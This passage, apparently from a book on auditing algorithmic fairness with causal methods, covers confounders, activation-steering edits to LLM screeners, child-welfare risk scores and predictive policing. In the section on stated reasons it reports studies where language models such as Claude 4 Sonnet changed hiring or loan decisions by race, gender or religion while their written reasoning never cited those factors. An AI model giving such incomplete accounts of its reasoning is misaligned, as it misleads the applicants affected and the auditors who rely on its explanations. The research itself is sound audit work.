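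A model can give too much weight even to an acceptable mediator. Grabowicz and colleagues describe loan officers who charge non-White applicants higher interest but ignore where applicants live. A developer trains a model on those decisions and leaves out race. If race and neighborhood are measured on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.6, the model gives neighborhood 0.6 times the weight that the loan officers gave race. A rule that lets the model consider neighborhood for a good business reason would also allow this. An auditor should therefore check both whether the system uses an acceptable variable and how strongly it does so.

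### Hidden causes and wrong arrows

All these calculations require the auditor to have measured the confounders. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example in which a system fires 5.8 percent of teachers whose classes started the year with low scores and 5.8 percent of those whose classes started with high scores. An auditor with no record of the schools' locations would find no difference between the two groups. But location affects both the scores and the risk of being fired, and after adjustment for it, the rates are 13 percent for teachers of low-scoring classes and 4.4 percent for teachers of high-scoring ones.

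Mediation analysis is also vulnerable to hidden common causes of the mediator and the decision. Suppose that half the men and half the women in the admissions example are well prepared, and that preparation affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The auditor can't see preparation, but the system can infer it from the essays. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the full results might be:

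| Department | Preparation | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | 360 of 500 (72%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| First | Weak | 120 of 300 (40%) | No applicants |
| Second | Good | No applicants | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Second | Weak | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

The totals match the original example. The first department admits 60 percent of each sex and the second admits 20 percent of each, so the formula still gives a direct effect of zero. Yet the system penalizes women by 12 points in the first department and 8 in the second. The penalty doesn't show in the admission rates because the women in each department are better prepared than the men.

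Preparation is equally common among men and women here, so it isn't a confounder of sex and admission. Assigning sex at random, if that were possible, would not solve the problem. Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* that even a randomized experiment can't reliably separate direct from indirect effects, because it doesn't randomize the mediator. They add that it is usually impossible to verify that every confounder has been measured. A paired-case audit that changed only the applicant's sex would reveal this penalty, but it requires rerunning the system, which an auditor who has only past decisions can't do.

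A wrong arrow in the causal graph can change the conclusion just as much. Suppose a lending tool, with the original percentages, approves 60 percent of applicants from one neighborhood and 20 percent from another, and 80 percent of White applicants but only 30 percent of Black applicants live in the first. The resulting 20-point gap between White and Black approval rates is an indirect effect if race affects where people can live, because neighborhood is then a mediator. If race and neighborhood are linked only by a common historical cause, neighborhood is a confounder and the gap is a spurious effect.

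Researchers classify such variables differently. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, while Binkyte and colleagues treat home address as a mediator. Binkyte and colleagues also say that effects of confounders should never count as discrimination, so under their rules redrawing one arrow would reduce discrimination from 20 points to zero. Plečko and Bareinboim's approach is safer here because it requires the auditor to decide whether spurious effects, too, are acceptable.

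### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A sensitivity analysis reports how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. For a hidden factor that people either have or lack, a simple version is:

hidden difference = (gap between the groups in how common the factor is) × (effect of the factor on the decision)

In the first department, all the women were well prepared but only 62.5 percent of the men were. Good preparation raised a man's chance of admission by 32 percentage points. The difference in preparation therefore gave women an advantage of 0.375 × 32, or 12 points, but a penalty of the same size cancelled it and left the admission rates equal.

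An auditor who hasn't measured preparation can calculate the result for a range of assumed values. The table shows how large the penalty on women could be even when men and women are admitted at equal rates.

| Women's lead in the share who are well prepared | Preparation adds 10 points | Preparation adds 20 points | Preparation adds 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 points | 2 | 4 | 6 |
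| 40 points | 4 | 8 | 12 |

To rule out a 5-point penalty, the university needs evidence that the true values aren't toward the bottom right. Test scores for a sample of applicants might provide that evidence.

Readers can also roughly check a published result using only the end of the confidence interval nearest to zero, according to *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026). For the direct effect in the census data, that is $9,980 − $1,049, or $8,931. Unmeasured factors would have to raise men's pay at least $8,931 above women's, without any direct effect of sex, before the interval included zero. Someone who knows government pay scales can judge whether, for example, unrecorded differences in seniority could account for a gap that large.

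*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a sensitivity analysis of a ruling that a system had failed a fairness requirement. As the assumed strength of hidden confounding rose from 0 to 1.5, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval never fell below about 0.21, still above the limit of 0.05. The ruling therefore held at every strength tested, but a regulator would also need to know how a strength of 1.5 compares with that of a familiar factor, such as income.

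Some analyses with the same name test something else. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's audit of its own AI system for deciding whether a health insurer should approve treatment in advance. When the company adjusted for one recorded factor at a time, differences in error rates by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within its tolerance of 5 percentage points. The results for race and ethnicity were less certain because some groups were small. This check shows that the main conclusions didn't depend on any single recorded factor, but it can't show how an important unrecorded factor would change them.

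## Causal tests inside a model and of its stated reasons

Mediation analysis of real applicants relies on mixed cases that nobody can observe, but an auditor can create them inside a neural network. The network turns each word of an application into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer until the last layer produces an answer. Anyone with access to the activations can record them, change some and let the network finish the calculation.

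### Finding race in a model and testing whether it matters

To check whether a model encodes an applicant's race, researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to predict it from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that a probe can sometimes beat chance even on noise. It proposes removing the information and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

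Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1 percent to "he" as the next word and 22.4 percent to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

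The researchers looked for the parts of the network that carry such effects by keeping the original sentence but giving one component the values it would have had for the altered sentence. The resulting change is that component's indirect effect. In one set of sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, the effect was concentrated in a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144.

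The same logic works for concepts a screener should use. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers shifted activations along a direction that represents expertise. Hiring rates changed in every model, so the models use that information. Their hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edited the internals of four models that had favored Black and female candidates once prompts included company details. The procedure for race has four steps, and they did the same for gender:

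1. Run the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few very large activations don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
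4. Run the model on the real applications. At every word and every layer, replace the activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the position of v along the direction.

Suppose the average along this direction is 3 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves applications at 3.4 and 0.8 to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the gap in interview rates then disappears, it depended on something represented along this direction.

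The edit reduced the gap, which had reached 12 points, to typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from artificial scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had written for their audit, but the edit also worked on real résumés with long company descriptions. The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the prompts that had produced bias.

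| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability is small except in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient, because its interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising every applicant to the rate of the most favored group would increase the average by half the racial gap plus half the gender gap, which is at most 12 points because neither gap was above 12. Leniency alone would not have removed the gaps, though. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Gemini, a rise from 53.5 to 67 percent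 would shrink a gap by only about a tenth.

### When only a college implies race

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding a line to each that said the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, and the colleges in each pair have roughly similar academic standing. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges.

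That result alone is ambiguous, because colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach. But the researchers had derived the race direction from texts unrelated to these colleges, and neutralizing it greatly reduced the preference. If the preference had been based only on Howard's computing courses, this edit should have made little difference. The preference for Howard therefore seems to have depended on the same internal signal as the preference for Black names.

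Besides race, that signal could include anything else the model associates with both Black names and Black colleges, such as family income. The edit might also have weakened the model's preferences in general. An auditor could check for this by testing whether the edited model still prefers candidates who have a required certificate.

The test matters because deleting names leaves many such clues in place. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for Singapore, varying details such as languages, hobbies and volunteer work. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender from these details and tended to favor details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

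### Edits that break the model

An edit to a model can remove bias by making its decisions worse overall. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched a small Gemma model for the part of its activations that represents race, then edited that part. Their bias score runs from 0, when every race gets the same decision on the same profile, to 50. In a college admissions task, replacing each applicant's race information with the average over all races cut the score from 13.5 to 5.8 and raised the acceptance rate by 5 points.

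Deleting a random part of the same size reduced the bias score to zero because the model then rejected everyone. In a hiring task, deleting the race information had the same result. The averaging edit also failed when the applicants' details came as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but the acceptance rate also fell, from 41 percent to 4 percent.

An auditor should therefore report acceptance rates alongside any bias score and compare each edit with a random one of the same size. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applied this control to an older method of removing information, and in two of three cases the random edit did more damage than the targeted one. As a second control, the study restored the deleted information to see whether performance recovered. If performance doesn't recover, the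 edit destroyed something else as well.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind of bias could increase another, with religion the most affected. Other edits only partly work. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering six models away from their preference for standard English reduced one measure of that preference by 7 to 21 percent.

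### Several routes to one decision

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) edited activations to measure bias rather than remove it. They gave models 1,000 loan applications with no stated gender, then shifted the activations along a gender direction in steps from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine). They measured each model's sensitivity to gender as the slope of its answers across these steps.

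For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the applicant's stated gender shifted the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 points, in women's favor. The slope was 5.1 points per unit in the same direction. When the researchers used first names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the difference was 4.3 points, so the ordinary paired audit had missed a preference that real names would trigger. However, the slope is a poor estimate of the preference's size, because the full range is two units, or about 10 points, which is more than twice the difference that names made.

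The results were stranger for Saul-7B, a legal model that had to decide whether to convict a defendant based on a single remark. Stating that the defendant was Black lowered the conviction rate by 14.7 points, while writing the remark in African American English raised it by 2.9 points. Moving the model's activations toward the Black end of a race direction raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points per unit, or by 4.6 with a direction derived from different texts. Cyberey and colleagues note that the two directions at least agree on the sign, and they consider internal tests more reliable than input tests. But stated race may affect this model through a different mechanism than implied race. A court would need to know the result for the kind of text it submits, which the internal test can't provide.

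Race can affect a model's output by several routes, so finding that the removal of one component makes no difference is weak evidence that the model ignores race. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) examined a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Disabling any one of its 12 layers removed at most 1.6 percent of the effect of race. Steering a single layer reduced the effect in seven of eight settings, with accuracy losses of up to 5.5 points. In the eighth, which used data on criminal defendants, strong steering increased the effect by 16.5 points.

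### Whether the stated reasons mention the cause

All of these edits require access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks edited only models with published weights, and could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only through their outputs. An outside auditor of a commercial model can likewise test only its outputs unless the developer grants more access.

Such an auditor can still test the model's explanations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might hope to catch discrimination by reading it. To check whether that would work, the auditor changes one fact, finds the cases where the decision changes, and looks for that fact in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks did this wherever models showed significant bias, using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has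 a trained reasoning mode, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. It changed its decision on 63 résumés without acknowledging a demographic factor in its reasoning for any of them.

In one case, the model assessed the same résumé under two names. It described an engineer with about 20 years of military computing experience. The model judged the skills transferable and the candidate "interview-worthy despite some format issues" when the name was Tamika Williams, but rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing the military background and the "outdated resume format". Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

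Some of the 63 changes may have been ordinary variation between runs, with no demographic reason to mention. But the 10-point gap means many were not, so the complete absence of mentions is strong evidence that reading the reasoning would not have revealed this bias.

### Searching for biases that models leave out

Karvonen and Marks knew which biases to look for, whereas Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the audited model's decisions. Another language model writes versions of each application with and without the factor. The researchers then use McNemar's test to check whether the decisions differ. They report a factor as an unmentioned bias if it has a significant effect and the audited model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision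 changed.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, but the models' stated reasons didn't include these preferences. The search also found factors that a standard audit would probably not include. One model favored Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish, and two approved more loans when the application was written in formal language. In a test with planted controls, the search caught 85 percent of the biases that a model was instructed to hide.

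The 30 percent limit is too high because it ignores decisions that change by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in 12.4 percent of the changed cases. The published p-value implies that about 350 of 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favor of the minority applicant and 130 against. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves 90 changes due to religion, or about a quarter of the total. A model that always disclosed the influence of religion would then cite it in about a quarter of the changed cases, and this method would still flag it for an undisclosed bias. Claude's 12.4 percent is about half that, so it seems to have left religion out, but less often than the raw figure suggests. Auditors could set the limit properly by rerunning identical applications to measure how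 often decisions change by chance.

A model can also pass by mentioning a factor and denying that it matters. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes called such details irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so Grok's short list of unmentioned biases is not good evidence that its explanations are accurate.

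*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's stated reasons contain nothing false but are too incomplete for anyone to predict its choice from them. Tan and colleagues found signs that asking for an explanation increased bias, so the request itself may change the decision. An employer that plans to keep written reasons for each rejection should therefore run its paired audit with explanations switched on.

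## Testing risk scores when past decisions changed the outcomes

Paired-case audits and tests of a model's internals don't need records of what happened to people, because they compare a tool's outputs with one another. A risk score is a prediction, so an auditor also has to compare it with later events, which often depend on what officials decided at the time.

US child-welfare agencies, for example, receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020). For each call, a worker decides whether to investigate the family, and some agencies give the worker a risk score. The worker needs to know the risk if the agency does nothing, but the records mix outcomes for families the agency investigated with outcomes for families it left alone.

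Suppose one kind of case has a 60 percent risk of a bad outcome without an investigation, and an investigation halves that risk. If the agency investigated 80 percent of these cases, the recorded rate of bad outcomes is 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 36 percent. A tool that correctly scores their risk without an investigation at 60 percent would appear to overstate it by 24 points, while a tool that scores it at 36 percent would match the records. If workers relied on the second tool and stopped investigating these cases, 60 percent of them would end badly.

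The records can even reverse the order of risk. Suppose milder cases have a 40 percent risk if left alone and a 20 percent risk if investigated, and the agency investigated only 10 percent of them. Their recorded rate is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 38 percent. A tool trained on the records would rank the milder cases as riskier than the more dangerous ones.

### Error rates for a decision nobody took

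Each case has two potential outcomes, as Maria had in the hiring example. Let Y⁰ be the outcome without an investigation and Y¹ the outcome with one, where 1 means a bad outcome and 0 means none. Coston and colleagues define the usual measures of accuracy in terms of Y⁰:

- Counterfactual precision is P(Y⁰ = 1 | flagged), the share of flagged cases that would end badly if left alone.
- The counterfactual true positive rate is P(flagged | Y⁰ = 1), the share of cases that would end badly that the tool flags.
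- The counterfactual false positive rate is P(flagged | Y⁰ = 0), the share of cases that would end well anyway that the tool flags.

These counterfactuals change the agency's decision and leave the family's race alone, so they avoid the objections to treating race as a cause. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of each kind and a tool flags all the dangerous ones:

| Measure | Against recorded outcomes | Against outcomes if left alone |
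|---|---|---|
| Precision | 36% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 49% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 51% | 40% |

Judged by the records, the tool does slightly worse than a coin toss, although it ranks every case correctly.

### The doubly robust estimate

An auditor can't see Y⁰, the outcome without an investigation, for families the agency investigated. One simple way to estimate it is to train a model on the uninvestigated cases and use it to predict Y⁰ for everyone. Another is to give the uninvestigated cases extra weight. Suppose the agency left alone 200 of 1,000 dangerous cases, and 120 of those 200 ended badly. Each uninvestigated case counts as five, which gives 120 × 5 = 600, the correct number of bad outcomes if the agency had investigated none of the 1,000. The prediction method fails if the outcome model is wrong, and the weighting method fails if the auditor has misjudged how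 often the agency investigates.

The doubly robust estimate combines them. It starts with the prediction for every case and then uses the weighted cases to correct the prediction's errors:

φ = s + (1 − T) / (1 − π) × (Y − s)

Here s is the predicted risk without an investigation, T is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it didn't, π is the estimated probability of an investigation, and Y is the recorded outcome. For an investigated case, 1 − T is zero, so φ equals s.

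Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 50 percent for the dangerous cases. Its predictions then add up to 500 bad outcomes. Among the 200 cases left alone, the model predicted 100 bad outcomes, but 120 occurred. Multiplying the shortfall of 20 by 5 gives 100, which brings the total to 600. The table shows what happens when either part is wrong.

| Predicted risk | Estimated share investigated | Total for 1,000 cases | Estimated risk |
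|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (wrong) | 80% (right) | 500 + 5 × 20 | 60% |
| 60% (right) | 50% (wrong) | 600 + 2 × 0 | 60% |
| 50% (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 500 + 2 × 20 | 54% |

The estimate is right if either model is right. Counterfactual precision is the average of φ over the flagged cases. The true positive rate is the sum of φ over the flagged cases divided by its sum over all cases, and the false positive rate is the same ratio with 1 − φ in place of φ.

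All of this depends on three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the agency took, and investigating one family doesn't affect another family's outcome.
- Exchangeability: the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome without an investigation.
- Positivity: every case had some chance of being left alone.

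Exchangeability is the weakest of these assumptions, and no test on the data can confirm it. Suppose that half of the dangerous cases have an 80 percent risk and half have a 40 percent risk. The files look identical, but workers hear the difference on the phone and investigate 95 percent of the higher-risk half and 65 percent of the rest. Of the 200 cases left alone, only 25 come from the higher-risk half, and 90 of the 200 end badly. The doubly robust estimate is then 45 percent, although the true average risk is 60 percent, and more data would not correct the error. Coston and colleagues consider the assumption plausible in their study because the data include most of the information workers use, including their own ratings of risk and danger.

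Even when positivity holds, a few families can determine the result. If the agency investigates 99 percent of some kind of case, each one it doesn't investigate counts as 100 in the audit. Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases in which an investigation is nearly certain, since workers don't need a score for them. That is sensible, but the audit then leaves out some of the most serious calls.

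### What the child-welfare data showed

Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 facts about each. The outcome was another call about the family within six months. They trained a standard model on the recorded outcomes of all calls and a counterfactual model on the calls the agency had not investigated.

The choice of evaluation determined which model looked better. The standard model looked better when tested against recorded outcomes, and the two were about equal when tested only on uninvestigated calls. The doubly robust evaluation favored the counterfactual model and indicated that the standard model underestimated risk for both Black and White families.

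Nobody knows the true values of Y⁰, so the researchers instead checked how well the models identified cases in which social workers later removed children from their homes. These were presumably among the most serious cases. If each model flagged half of all calls, about the share the agency investigates, the counterfactual model would catch 73 percent of the removal cases and the standard model just over 50 percent. The counterfactual model would score a randomly chosen removal case above a randomly chosen case without a removal 62 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the standard model and 50 percent for random guessing.

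This supports the doubly robust result, because neither model was trained on data on removals. But the 62 percent score is modest, and it measures agreement with social workers' decisions, which could be mistaken. A second phone call is also an imperfect sign that a child came to harm.

### Corrections that make fairness worse

Past decisions can also distort comparisons between groups. Coston and colleagues imagine teachers using a tool to predict who will fail an exam without tutoring. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone tutored passes. Suppose 20 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and the tool flags exactly those 40. All 100 boys pass, including the 20 it flagged, so its recorded false positive rate is 20 percent for boys and zero for girls. An auditor using these records would call the tool biased against boys,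 even though it correctly predicted which students would fail without tutoring.

Correcting a gap in error rates that appears only in recorded outcomes can create a real gap. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in two groups that had the same risk of a bad outcome without treatment. In the simulation, officials treated 71 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and treatment reduced the risk by 90 percent. The researchers then applied a standard correction that equalizes error rates on recorded outcomes. The table shows a version of the false negative rate, calculated as 1 minus the average score of the people who have the bad outcome.

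| False negative rate | Often-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcomes, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes if left alone, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes if left alone, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction removed a 2-point gap in the records but created a 6-point gap in the risk that matters, to the disadvantage of the group that officials had already treated less often. The researchers didn't test this on the Allegheny data, where error rates were already similar across races, so the size of the effect in a real agency is unknown.

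Later work applies corrections to the counterfactual rates instead. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) does this with doubly robust estimates, and *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) extends the measures to people who belong to several protected groups.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

In Allegheny County, the agency could record a second call whether or not it had investigated the first, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this lack of outcome data the selective labels problem. Fraud investigators also face it, as did Amsterdam when it trained a welfare tool on past investigations.

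Suppose a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 630 repay. If it had lent to everyone, between 630 and 930 would have repaid, and the data alone can't narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers by assuming that acceptance doesn't depend on anything relevant outside the data and that similar applicants had some chance of either decision. If the decision-maker knew more than the data contain, the paper derives only a range.

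A bank with a strict cutoff violates the second assumption, because nobody below the cutoff ever gets a loan. To fix this, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Other institutions can't experiment so easily. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of deciding bail by a coin flip.

An auditor checking fairness can compare selection rates without the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, but comparing error rates requires either using only accepted people or predicting the missing outcomes. Using only accepted people is risky. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a change in the population can look harmless among people with known outcomes while performance falls sharply for a subgroup whose outcomes are missing.

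The problem is more serious in medicine. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect to recover poorly, and nobody then learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgments of what would have happened had life support continued. These judgments are better than nothing, but the experts may share the pessimism that led the doctors to stop treatment.

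### A target that measures the wrong thing

Even a complete record is of little use if it measures the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year. It didn't use race as an input.

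The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who checked only how well the tool predicted costs would have passed it. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

However, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the tool automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers give several possible reasons, including barriers to getting care such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by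 doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so a count of conditions could have the same flaw as cost. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and again found that Black patients were less healthy at the same score. They checked that the program hadn't greatly changed patients' health, because a large change would have given their comparison the same problem as the child-welfare records.

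To measure how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
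| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the cutoff, to 26.7 percent. The study's more widely quoted result is that removing the bias would raise their share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The simulation never moved sicker White patients up from below the cutoff, so 26.7 percent is probably a better guide to what changing the prediction target would achieve.

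The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 percent. An auditor may be able to compare targets with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for doing so on health-care claims from a sample of 1,024 patients.

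### Tools that change their own evidence

Once an agency starts using a tool, the tool's scores influence decisions and therefore the outcomes that auditors later use to judge it. Suppose a tool gives 100 cardiac arrest patients a 90 percent chance of dying, and doctors withdraw life support from all of them. All 100 die, including ten who would have lived, and the tool looks slightly too optimistic in the records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that models can harm patients in this way and still distinguish well between high and low risk after deployment. It also proves that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment has changed nothing. For example, a child-welfare score of 60 percent should look too high afterward if it leads to effective investigations.

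In policing, such effects can build up over time. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model a single officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn contains one ball for each past crime record, colored by area. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area, and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

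Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to Area A and 11 percent of visits to Area B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52 percent of visits. But if B already gets 60 percent, those visits produce (0.60 × 0.11) / (0.60 × 0.11 + 0.40 × 0.10), or 62 percent, of the new records, so B's share of visits rises again. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every visit.

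The process can be very slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, B's expected path reaches 60 percent only after about 14,000 more crimes, which would take one officer centuries. It is much faster when the difference between areas is larger and the software discards old records. In a simulation based on drug crime in two areas of Oakland, with 1 percent of records disappearing each day, the model was sending all patrols to the busier area within 1,000 days, although the correct share was 56.7 percent. Adding crimes that residents report reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

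The researchers propose discarding a larger share of the records from the area that gets more patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10 percent, but A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's leaves nine from each, which correctly indicates equal rates. This remedy uses the same principle as the weights in the doubly robust estimate and has a similar weakness. It assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if officers don't.

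Retraining on incomplete outcomes can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a lender retrains only on the people it accepted, and its model can end up arbitrarily far from the one it would reach with everyone's outcomes.

### How far simulation can look ahead

Before deployment, developers can simulate these effects, but the results depend on numbers they often have to guess. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated lending with credit scores from 2003. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Under these assumptions, a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, because 75 × 2/3 = 150 × 1/3.

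If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from borrowers with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, and these borrowers can expect their scores to rise. But a rule that required equal lending rates for Black and White applicants made the bank lend to so many riskier Black applicants that the average Black borrower's score fell. When a default cost ten times the profit from a repaid loan, the bank lent less overall and the same rule did not cause this decline. The rule would have passed a test of lending rates alone in both cases.

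Valdrighi and colleagues used the same source of data but assumed that a refusal lowers a score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed that it has no effect. Valdrighi and colleagues gave fairness a weight from 0 to 1 against the lender's losses. They defined fairness as a low refusal rate for the worse-off group. Before deployment, more fairness always increased the lender's losses. After one round of loans, some low weights led to larger losses than a higher weight did and were no fairer. This was true of every weight below 0.09 if repayment added 37.5 points to a score, below 0.19 if it added 75, and below 0.27 if it added 150. When fairness was instead defined as equal refusal rates, the lender's losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

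They also found that accuracy can improve because people become worse off. In one simulation, repayment did not raise a score and a default lowered it by 150 points. Lending to more high-risk Black applicants led to more defaults. The tool then correctly rejected those people, and its accuracy rose. An auditor who monitored only accuracy after deployment would have recorded an improvement.

Simulation is most useful for showing which unknowns matter. *FairSense* (2025) varies both the settings a developer controls, such as the cutoff for a loan, and those it doesn't, such as how far a default lowers a score. If a lending rule causes harm only when a default lowers a score by more than 100 points, the lender knows to measure that drop before launch. It could look at the later scores of past borrowers, or compare applicants just above the old cutoff with those just below it. Even with good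 estimates, a simulation can forecast only so far ahead. Liu and colleagues modeled a single round of lending, partly because changes in the economy might matter more than the bank's decisions over longer periods.

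## Two audited systems followed into use

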